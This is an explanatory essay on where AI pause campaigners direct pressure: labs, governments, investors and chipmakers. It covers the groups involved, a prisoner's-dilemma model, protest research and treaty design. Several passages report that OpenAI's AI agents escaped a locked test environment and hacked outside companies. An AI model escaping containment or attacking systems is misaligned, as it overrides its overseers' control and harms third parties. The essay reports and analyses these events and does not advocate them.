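# Where AI pause advocates should aim their pressure: labs, governments, investors or chipmakers

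## What pause advocates want and whom they could press

In debates over artificial intelligence (AI), a pause is a halt to building more powerful frontier AI until its builders can show that it is safe. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and the companies that build it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called labs. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Several groups have since campaigned for a longer halt. They mostly agree about the danger but disagree about whom to press: the labs, governments, the investors who fund the work, or the few firms that make AI chips.

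### What a pause would stop, and why people want one

PauseAI's *Theory of Change* calls for a worldwide halt to frontier development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. An older, more detailed proposal from PauseAI (2024) would apply to any general model that has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, or is expected by its makers to outperform GPT-4. A new international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would have to approve both large training runs and the release of finished models. Narrow systems, such as an image recogniser for diagnosing cancer, would be exempt. Labs passed GPT-4's level long ago, so a pause adopted now would need a different threshold.

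PauseAI acknowledges in the same proposal that nobody may ever find a way to keep such systems under control, and says that in that case training should never resume. Its position is therefore closer to that of groups that want an outright ban than the word "pause" suggests.

Advocates want a pause mainly because they fear losing control of the technology, and much of that fear comes from inside the labs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved the control and monitoring of its models well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Two months earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests safety methods,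 puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, in a post reproduced in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who put her degree on hold to volunteer for PauseAI and who thinks extinction could come within two years. Other advocates worry about more immediate problems, including lost jobs, electricity bills and surveillance.

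The wider public leans the same way in polls. In a US poll released by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all mental tasks, until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. However, FLI has taken a side in this debate, and agreeing with a pollster doesn't show that someone will act. Wiblin (2026) points out in *Feel powerless about AI risk* that large majorities already want slower development but do not yet rank it among their top concerns.

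### Why nobody wants to stop alone

Many people at the labs are worried, but the labs say competition keeps them going. In July 2026, staff at the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter in which they urged the US government to back an international framework for slowing development. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories accept that no lab can realistically slow down by itself.

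In a simple example, two labs, A and B, must each decide independently whether to pause or race, and neither can bind the other. The payoffs below are invented and represent how good each outcome looks to each lab, with higher numbers better.

| | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

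If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B. So both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each kind of pressure campaigners could apply changes the table in a different way.

A conditional pause is a promise by one lab to stop if every other major lab credibly stops too. If A and B both make the promise and keep it, both stop and each gets 3. If only A makes it, the condition is never met, so A goes on racing and gets the same 1 as before. A therefore loses nothing by promising, provided it can tell whether B has really stopped. If B promises but trains in secret, it gets 4 if A doesn't find out. If A catches B early, the race restarts and each gets 1. When the probability of A catching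 it is p, cheating is worth 4 − 3p to B on average, against 3 for honesty, so on these numbers B keeps its word only when p is above one third. The demand therefore depends mainly on whether the labs' promises are credible, and inspection would make them so.

Suppose a government fines any lab that races, and the fine is worth 2. Racing alone now yields 2 instead of 4, and racing together yields −1 instead of 1. Pausing is then the better choice whatever the other lab does, as it would be with any fine above 1. But the fine has to apply to both labs. If A's government fines A and nobody fines B, A pauses and gets 0 while B races and gets 4. The economist Christian Catalini raised this objection to the July letter, asking why China would wait if US labs paced themselves. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes his objection alongside other criticisms.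 Most pause groups end up asking for a treaty for the same reason.

**The loss of money or chips.** Investors who pull out, or who charge more for their capital, change the payoffs in the table much as a fine does. To work, this pressure must lower the value of racing by more than 1 for both labs, and other investors must not make up the difference. A cut in the supply of chips removes the choice to race instead of lowering its value. If neither lab can get the chips for a bigger model, neither can race, and only the joint pause is left. If only A is cut off, B can still race.

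How well the example fits the real labs depends mostly on that 4. Suppose A's leaders came to believe that winning the race might well end in disaster, so that racing alone was worth only 2 to them. A would then pause if it felt sure that B would (3 beats 2) and would still race if B raced (1 beats 0). Two labs in that position need reassurance more than punishment. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes of PauseAI make a similar distinction between real decision-makers. They say that some think the race is inevitable and stay in it for fear of something worse, and that these people need to see a cooperative way out. Others, they say, will gamble everyone's lives to win, and only binding rules will hold them. A campaign aimed at lab executives therefore assumes that enough of them belong to the first group.

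Not everyone accepts that the labs are trapped. "They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, in response to the July letter. He is partly right, since OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke out. A lab can evidently stop alone for a while. PauseAI makes the narrower claim that no company or country will risk its position by stopping for long while its rivals carry on, and the record so far fits that. Anthropic had committed to pause if its AI became too dangerous, but dropped that commitment in February 2026, according to Stop The AI Race, a group that marches on the labs. The number of competitors also makes the problem harder. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would "figure something out" if the race were only between himself and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, but other companies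 are competing too.

### The groups

**PauseAI** began in Utrecht in May 2023, when Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and held a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. It now organises in more than 15 countries and wants a pause based on a binding treaty. It mainly targets governments, which it tries to influence by organising voters visibly enough that politicians take their views into account. It uses protests mainly to show how many of these voters there are and how serious they are.

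**PauseAI US** is a separate organisation from PauseAI. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, founded it, and it has been a registered California nonprofit since January 2024. It lobbies Congress and educates the public in favour of a treaty, but it expects most of its effect to come from making milder safety measures look moderate by comparison. PauseAI has listed Elmore among the heads of its national chapters, but has since withdrawn its support from the US leadership. Its post *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* gives the reason that attacking people's character conflicts with PauseAI's commitment to nonviolence. According to commenters on that post, Elmore argues that harsh public criticism is justified because polite criticism is too easy to ignore in an emergency. Several of them thought PauseAI's rule against attacking people's character was too strict,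 even where they disliked Elmore's manner.

**StopAI** came out of an earlier dispute over breaking the law. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who launched it in 2024, had both been involved in PauseAI. They wanted to use illegal civil disobedience, which PauseAI explicitly rejects. "I kicked them out," Elmore told the reporter Sharon Goldman, whose article *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of the split.

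StopAI follows Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, British climate groups known for disruptive protest, and maintains that nonviolent resistance can win quickly once enough people join, as UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) describes. PauseAI wants politicians and ordinary voters to feel comfortable associating with it, and its leaders think it would lose credibility with them if it looked like a band of rebels. Which group is right depends on how outsiders react to disruption. StopAI also makes a stronger demand. Its *Stop AI Proposal* asks governments to permanently ban smarter-than-human AI. Day to day, it targets the labs, whose San Francisco headquarters it pickets and has blockaded. Neither of StopAI's founders is still a member; the group says it removed both in 2025.

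**Stop the AI Race**, led by the filmmaker and former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, held its first march on the San Francisco labs on 21 March 2026. It wants the chief executive of every major lab to commit publicly to a conditional pause. The novelist Robin Sloan joined a march, drawn by an objective that somebody could conceivably meet.

**ControlAI**, founded in 2023, wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Its *Superintelligent AI* presents the ban as a way to prevent an extinction risk on a par with nuclear war. The group mainly targets legislators, whom it briefs in person.

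**The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)** is by far the oldest of these groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 to work on the theory of advanced AI, and it has since turned largely to arguing that nobody should build superintelligence. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in March 2023 that a six-month halt was far too little, because a too-powerful AI built under present conditions would kill everyone on Earth. MIRI mainly presses governments for a treaty. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) outlines one in which an international body would monitor AI development and enforce a ban on large training runs.

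**The Future of Life Institute**, founded in 2014, wrote the letter that gave PauseAI its name and is now PauseAI's largest single funder. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists agree that it is safe. Its open letters address labs and governments together, and it also funds polling and other people's campaigns.

**Irreplaceable** is the newcomer, and its plan starts in 2026. It asks for "a say, a stake, a slowdown" and focuses more on data centres, layoffs and children's safety than on extinction. Its partners in a national walkout on 20 October 2026 included National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement, Public Citizen and Stop the AI Race. Its main target is Congress. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* aims for binding federal rules by January 2030, which is late for anyone who shares Rehman's two-year horizon.

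### Four kinds of target

Pause advocates can press labs, governments, investors or AI chipmakers, and few groups confine themselves to one. StopAI pickets companies to get a ban from governments. Stop the AI Race addressed chief executives in the spring and summer of 2026. In September, as Trazzi (2026) announced in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, it marched to City Hall to ask San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to enforce a pause within the city. PauseAI names two routes to a worldwide halt, a treaty and the chip supply chain, where so few firms control some steps that a single one could stop everyone. It would lobby those firms and the governments with power over them.

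Some of this mixing is a deliberate division of labour. Da Rui and Fournes expect policy groups such as ControlAI and MIRI to draft proposals and brief politicians, while PauseAI supplies the voters who make it safe for them to agree. They accept that more radical activists have a role in forcing the issue onto the agenda, but they will not ally with anyone they expect to foster violence.

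## Pressing the AI companies with protests, blockades and hunger strikes

Campaigners who target the labs point first to how few people would have to agree. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts names four: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. All four call AI a huge risk but keep building it. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) doubts that a pause would fail if they met and decided on one. They would also need China's leader to agree, but she sees no reason to assume that he is unreasonable or that they have nothing he wants. Her post consists mostly of questions, and she leaves the hardest one, how each side would check on the others, for the executives to work out. Still, the post puts the burden of proof on people who call coordination impossible without visibly having tried it.

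Protesters also don't need to convince these executives that the danger exists, since they already say so in public. Many of their employees are worried too, and have to walk past the protesters at the door. Guido Reichstadter, who fasted outside Anthropic in 2025, said "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," comparing his task to Abraham's bargain with God to spare Sodom if it held ten righteous people.

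### Asking for a promise

Reichstadter, a co-founder of StopAI, stopped eating on 1 September 2025. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), he took only water, vitamins and electrolytes, and demanded that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI, use its resources to end the global race through international negotiations, and have Amodei explain what gives him the right to risk other people's lives. He sent Amodei a letter through the lobby's security guard and said he would fast until Amodei agreed to meet him. Two weeks in, the company had not responded publicly. He ended the fast after 30 days.

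Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters a few days after Reichstadter began his. Trazzi stopped within about a week, after he fainted and two doctors told him to stop. Sheremet continued for longer but stopped before Reichstadter did. Trazzi wanted much less than Reichstadter. He asked Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development if all the other major companies agreed to do the same.

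Stop the AI Race grew out of that request. Its invitation to the march of 21 March 2026 asked Altman, Musk and Amodei for the same conditional pause, with independent auditors to verify compliance (Stop The AI Race, 2026). Futurism reported that nearly 200 people marched from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI; Trazzi had expected about 140. Thirteen groups joined the march of 11 July, and the demand was changed to mention China explicitly. Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, reported hundreds of protesters, and Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, put the crowd in the low hundreds. Both marches were small for street protests but large for this cause.

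Hunger strikes returned in November 2026. On the 23rd, Elliot Callender, 22, began fasting outside Anthropic to make it stop work on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems. He listed eight conditions, any one of which would end the strike, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). The easiest to meet is a warning on every Anthropic product under the heading "AI might kill everyone". Another would have the company halt all AI development and put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty. Callender was on his tenth day when Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, reported on the strike on 2 December. Anthropic could end the strike by printing the warning, which would bring publicity without slowing the company's AI development.

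### Blocking the doors

Between October 2024 and February 2025, StopAI members repeatedly blocked the entrances to OpenAI's San Francisco offices. On 22 February 2025 they chained the front doors shut and sat in front until police removed some of them. Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity", the idea that someone may break a lesser law to prevent an imminent and greater harm. One of his co-defendants, Wynd Kaufmyn, had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years and believed there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years.

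The blockades probably did not slow OpenAI down. KQED noted that the office was closed for the weekend when its doors were chained. StopAI's members mostly defended the blockades as publicity. They admitted obstructing the business and used the criminal case to draw attention to their warning. A member of their defence team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a theatre. StopAI said the trial would be the first time a jury had considered the extinction threat from AI. Organisers had also hoped that an acquittal would leave them free to keep blocking the doors, although a trial verdict does not generally bind later courts.

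In June 2026 a jury convicted Kaufmyn, then 68, of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse during a riot, according to Local News Matters. Reichstadter had already gone back to jail in December 2025, after police arrested him outside OpenAI in apparent violation of a court order. The group's core once fit into a single house in West Oakland, so it can't absorb many such losses.

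### What the labs have said since

The labs' leaders came much closer to the protesters' language during 2026. How much of that the protests caused is harder to say.

At Davos in January, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing, and he said, "I think so." Stop the AI Race cites this as proof that public pressure works, since Trazzi had asked him for much the same thing four months earlier. It is the campaign's best evidence, but it isn't very strong. Hassabis presented his answer as a long-held wish for an international research centre, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, to take the final steps together. He also said that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be no use without worldwide agreement, and he made no promise about what DeepMind would do. The journalist Robert Wright,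 quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), thought the answer was easy to give because nobody expected the other companies to agree.

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The company removed that commitment on 24 February. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: tests could not show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Under the new policy, Anthropic will set public goals and grade itself on them, report on risk every three to six months, and follow a further set of commitments only when it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

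This weakens the case for seeking promises from executives. Anthropic's pause commitment was stronger than the one Trazzi was asking for because it did not depend on rivals, but the company rewrote it before reaching the levels where it expected compliance to become hardest. A lab could also rewrite a conditional pause unless somebody outside the company can enforce it.

In June, the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm on AI's effects on society, published an account of how much of the company's own work Claude had taken over. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. The institute said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. It added that if systems existed to verify that others had really stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided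 other developers near the frontier did so too.

Pause advocates disagreed about what Anthropic had said. PauseAI welcomed it in a post titled *Anthropic calls for an AI pause over safety concerns*, while ControlAI responded with *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*. ControlAI's title is closer to the text. Anthropic predicted what it would do under conditions that did not yet exist, and Trazzi objected before the July march that a chief executive who "expects" to pause hasn't committed to anything. The statement was still the closest any lab had come to the campaign's wording. Anthropic published it days after filing confidentially to go public, and critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

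In July, Hassabis proposed a US standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch. Semafor reported that labs could then coordinate a slowdown if major risks came to light. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter followed on 28 July. Its signatories asked for "technical and governance tools" to pace development, but did not ask any company to slow down. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause now but wanted to be able to have one later.

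In September, Amodei and Altman both advocated government intervention to control the pace of frontier AI development, according to Trazzi. This went further than asking for tools, but it left the decision to Washington. Their statements did not commit either company to stopping when the others did, which is what the marchers had asked for.

Other events explain much of this shift at least as well as the protests do. Anthropic tied its endorsement of the July letter to its own research on recursive self-improvement, and Nolan connects the alarm to the breakout of OpenAI's agents that month. Axios reported that Altman told reporters he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. Executives with that access had their own reasons to want Washington involved. The protests may have made journalists more likely to ask about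 a pause and employees more likely to sign, but so far the evidence for that is mostly the order of events.

One report suggests that activists are reaching staff. The journalist Jasmine Sun wrote in November 2026 that some Anthropic employees had begun asking whether the company should stop training better frontier models even if competitors carried on. Amodei rejected the idea and urged staff to stop listening to outside activists, which suggests that some employees were listening.

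Trazzi changed his target during the year. In March his group treated Hassabis's answer as a first step for the other chief executives to match. By July he was explaining why the executives' expectations weren't commitments. In September he turned to San Francisco's city government, hoping it would declare an AI emergency. He reasoned that the executives had asked for government action and the federal government had not responded. A city might act faster, but a pause enforced only in San Francisco would leave DeepMind in London, and every lab in China, free to continue.

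### How the public reacts to disruption

Blockades might work indirectly, by winning over the public. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) is the main experimental evidence against this. In six experiments, the researchers showed people accounts of protests by various movements, including campaigns for animal rights and against abortion, and varied how extreme the tactics were. People supported a movement less when its members blocked roads or vandalised property than when they protested moderately. In five of the six experiments, they also supported the cause itself less. They identified less with the protesters, whatever they had thought about the issue beforehand.

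But a radical group can lose support and still increase support for moderate groups in its movement. When radical groups change support for moderate ones, researchers call it the radical flank effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a radical one in the same movement. Radical tactics had this effect, but radical demands did not. If that holds for AI, StopAI's blockades could make PauseAI look reasonable, but its demand for a permanent ban would not. That would also be a problem for PauseAI US, which stays within the law and hopes its demands will make milder measures look moderate.

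A study of real protests found a small effect in the same direction. In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from about 50% to about 53%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have increased their support for Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group, so the researchers could not rule out other causes.

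These findings may not transfer well to AI. Most Britons already knew about climate change and had a familiar moderate organisation to turn to. StopAI and PauseAI are much less well known, and the radical flank effect depends on people telling the groups apart, which is harder when their names are so similar. StopAI also inconvenienced far fewer people than a motorway blockade does, so it probably caused less anger and attracted less notice. None of the three studies tested hunger strikes, where the protester bears the harm, and none measured whether a company changed its behaviour.

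Confusion is especially damaging where violence is involved. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its offices after threats that authorities believed came from Sam Kirchner, a StopAI co-founder who had recently left the group. In April 2026, a man who had posted on PauseAI's public chat server allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's home. Both groups condemned the attack and said the man had never been a member, but Goldman found that both faced questions about whether their warnings radicalise people.

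### Whether to protest Anthropic

Anthropic attracts more of this pressure than its conduct alone would explain, since its rivals are building the same technology. It is also a target because it presents itself as the safety-minded lab, which lets protesters appeal to its own statements, and because many people in AI safety have friends there.

On 18 November 2026, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a public attack on the company's reputation for safety. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using safety branding to court investors and employees while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*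 (Frank, 2026) reports that about 430 people had signed by the following evening. They include the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Nate Soares of MIRI.

The central charge is partly documented. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment and told investors in November that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research (Davis, 2026, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*). But not everyone who signed wants a pause. Constantin (2026) points out in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories include accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, such as Guillaume Verdon, founder of the e/acc movement. If Verdon and Soares both hope to gain from a weaker Anthropic, at least one of them is wrong about the effects.

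Some people who share Holly Elmore's preference for harsh public criticism argue that anyone who knowingly endangers everyone by building frontier AI should lose the prestige the work now brings. Karthik Tadepalli makes a milder version of the case against Anthropic in particular. In *The pro-Anthropic protest* (2026), he complains that demonstrators on the day of the share sale carried signs full of inside jokes and appeals to the company's conscience. One speaker shouted "shut it down!" and then hurried back to the microphone to explain that he meant only recursive self-improvement. Tadepalli thinks this looks like a family squabble to a reporter.

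Critics in the AI safety community worry that a harsher tone would drive away the employees most likely to help. Of the 1,134 people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Tadepalli replies that when he helped organise the University of California graduate students' strike in 2022, many students feared hurting their relationship with an adviser they liked, but the professors he talked to understood that the dispute wasn't personal. The comparison is limited, because the strikers wanted better treatment from the university, not an end to their professors' research.

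The critics also argue that weakening Anthropic would strengthen OpenAI or a Chinese lab. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety work. Amodei also told his staff, in the exchange Sun reported, that Anthropic has to keep winning to keep the world safe.

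That could be true. But any lab head who believed his own company was the most careful would say the same, and if they all act on it, the race never ends. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warns about "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Settling the matter would require knowing how much safer Anthropic's conduct really is and whether the customers and researchers it lost would go to a more reckless lab, which neither side has shown.

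The objection applies less to Stop the AI Race, which makes the same demand of every lab and asks none of them to stop first. It applies more directly to Callender's demand that Anthropic halt all AI development. His demand for a warning would be much easier for Anthropic to meet, and if the company agrees, he intends to ask OpenAI for the same.

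## Pressing governments through lobbying, voters and a treaty

A government can stop every lab in its territory on the same day and punish any that continues. William Lawrence, a co-founder of the Sunrise Movement who won a Democratic nomination for the US House in August 2026, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic will never slow down while they compete for market share. He thinks only the federal government has the power to intervene, according to Common Dreams. But a US law applies only in the US, so most groups that press governments also want a treaty.

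FLI came to this position gradually. Its 2023 letter mainly addressed the labs, and asked governments to impose a moratorium only if the labs would not stop quickly. No lab stopped, and The Deep View's *Poll*, written about a year later, described one of the industry's reasons, which was that nothing would require other countries to pause even if the EU or the US did. In October 2025 FLI published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, which no company can impose on its rivals. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of FLI have also testified at Canadian Parliament hearings on AI risk.

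### What a treaty would have to do

If superintelligence would kill everyone, as MIRI expects, a ban that lets one country keep building towards it would offer little protection. In TIME, Yudkowsky called for a ban with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and said countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI later drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition and accept the same limits. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in PauseAI's 2024 proposal, and require monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. Countries would track AI chips and move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip widely used for AI) into facilities that inspectors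 can monitor.

Some arithmetic helps explain the figure of 16. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at best, so 16 of them perform 1.6 × 10^16 and would take about 6 × 10^7 seconds, or two years, to reach the banned level. Someone hiding a small cluster could therefore break the rule only very slowly, and someone who linked many small clusters together would be easier to catch.

Better training methods would weaken the limit over time. If they cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, after three years a run just under the limit would achieve what takes 27 times as much computing today. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make training more efficient. This restriction is probably the hardest part to enforce, because inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can track research. If a country cheats, members could respond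 with measures ranging from sanctions to, as a last resort, disabling the facility.

**Would China sign a treaty?** President Trump opposes slowing down because he thinks China would gain an advantage. Da Rui and Fournes reply that this belief is partly self-fulfilling, since each side races because it expects the other to. They point out that a Communist Party plenum called for AI safety oversight in 2024, that China's 2025 safety framework lists loss of control among the risks, and that leading Chinese scientists have signed warnings about catastrophe. This is evidence that some Chinese officials and scientists take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that Beijing would let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Da Rui and Fournes also report that Beijing is preparing a $295 billion data centre plan. PauseAI had no organised presence in Asia when they wrote.

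ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* calls for individual countries to pass their own restrictions first, without waiting for a joint start, and then build enough consensus for a treaty. This lets campaigners win national restrictions before there is a treaty. But the first countries to act face the problem in the two-lab example, where a fine on one lab leaves the other free to race.

### Briefing lawmakers one at a time

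ControlAI thinks that most politicians have never had anyone explain the danger to them. Its plan is to design policies against superintelligence, then inform every relevant person in the democratic process and ask each to take a public position. The policies include bans on deliberately developing superintelligence and on precursors such as automated AI research, as well as a licensing system for advanced AI.

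ControlAI began cold-contacting UK parliamentarians in late 2024. By 5 May 2026, with about three staff working on UK lawmakers, it had held more than 160 meetings and gained 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About half of the politicians it met who had not already supported the campaign signed up. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. The group's outreach is also growing abroad. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) gives a total of 279 lawmakers briefed by March, in addition to more than 90 US congressional offices.

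The signatures commit politicians to less than ControlAI's own goal. The UK statement recognises the extinction risk, says superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. It doesn't mention a pause or a ban, so a politician could sign it and then vote for safety testing instead.

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, went further, proposing an amendment to the government's cyber security bill that was drafted with ControlAI's input. It would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency, such as one likely to cause large-scale harm to human life. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The power would not stop anyone from training a larger model outside an emergency, but a government would need something like it to enforce a pause. The Commons had not considered the amendment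 by early May.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a forum study by lgonza and a co-author, is the fullest assessment of this work. It compares the campaign with eight others in the UK, on subjects from climate to Palestine. ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, slightly more than the People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on EU membership that had well-connected founders and a sympathetic press. Zero Hour, a small climate group with a similar approach, recruited about 45.

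Those figures are impressive for three people, but the comparison has serious limits. Both authors belong to a community that some ControlAI staff founded, and they gave ControlAI a chance to comment on the draft. They also chose the eight campaigns themselves. Signing a parliamentary motion is a much smaller commitment than backing a particular law, and the authors acknowledge that some signatories might have reached the same view anyway as news coverage of AI grew. In the discussion of *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, a spot check of five random MPs who had signed found a speech about superintelligence by one, Ben Lake, and nothing comparable from the other four.

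**The labs have better access.** Even if campaigners win regulation, the regulated companies may have shaped it to suit themselves, a problem known as regulatory capture. From late 2024 to late 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 UK ministerial meetings with the AI industry, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings, while everyone outside the industry combined had 28. Meetings don't prove undue influence, but now that Amodei and Altman are asking for government control, their companies will probably help write the rules.

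How much industry influence matters depends on the kind of rule. Under a licensing system, officials must judge each model and rely on the labs for much of the information. Large companies can also afford the paperwork more easily than small ones. A fixed limit on training, like the one MIRI proposes, leaves less to negotiate once it is in force, though lobbyists could still get it raised before then.

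### Whether persuaded politicians act

PauseAI accepts that briefings persuade people but doubts that persuasion is enough. At its conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes think this is typical. A politician who acts on AI risk has to oppose an industry her government is trying to attract, and she alone takes the blame if she turns out to be wrong. Voters make it safer for her to act when they write to her, show up in person and remember the issue at the next election. Their letters need to be numerous and sincere, but they don't have to be well argued.

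PauseAI spent less than $600,000 building such a constituency between its founding in 2023 and mid-2026. By then it had only enough money to last until October, and it wanted about $1 million a year to expand. Its most visible success was a march in London on 28 February 2026, when more than 300 people walked from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) called it the largest protest yet to focus specifically on AI. Although PauseAI mainly wants to influence governments, it aimed its biggest march at the labs. The marchers asked chief executives to support a pause publicly, as a first step towards binding international regulation.

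The forum study partly supports both sides. The Big Ask, a Friends of the Earth campaign launched in 2005, got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs and built a coalition of more than 100 organisations. The government announced a climate bill 18 months later, and it became law in 2008. ControlAI had signatures and an amendment after 16 months. But more than 10,000 emails from ControlAI's UK subscribers produced only an estimated five to ten signatories, or at least 1,000 emails for each. Emails seem to be a poor way to change a politician's mind. PauseAI argues that they make politicians who already agree more willing to act, but nobody has measured that effect.

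Da Rui and Fournes also concede that countries agreed to a moratorium on human cloning without a strong movement behind it. They think AI is different because companies and governments have much more to gain by continuing to develop it. That seems right, and it is the best reason to think briefings alone won't be enough.

PauseAI US has been moving from street protests towards meetings with congressional offices. If the visitors are constituents, these meetings combine lobbying with voter pressure, because the politician hears the argument from people who can vote against her. A director of PauseAI Australia, a maths teacher with no political connections, reported in a comment on da Rui and Fournes's post that emailing and meeting politicians does shift their thinking, but "way too gradually".

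**A larger movement may want something else.** The same director estimated that about half of the people who join PauseAI Australia care much less about extinction than about other grievances against AI. PauseAI tries to prevent drift with a charter, a code of conduct and a brand licence it can withdraw from chapters. Yet it also recruits through more immediate worries, with the campaign "AI is not just coming for your job", and it organised the London march with groups focused on present-day harms. According to da Rui and Fournes, people who came because of those harms ended up supporting a pause at the assembly afterwards.

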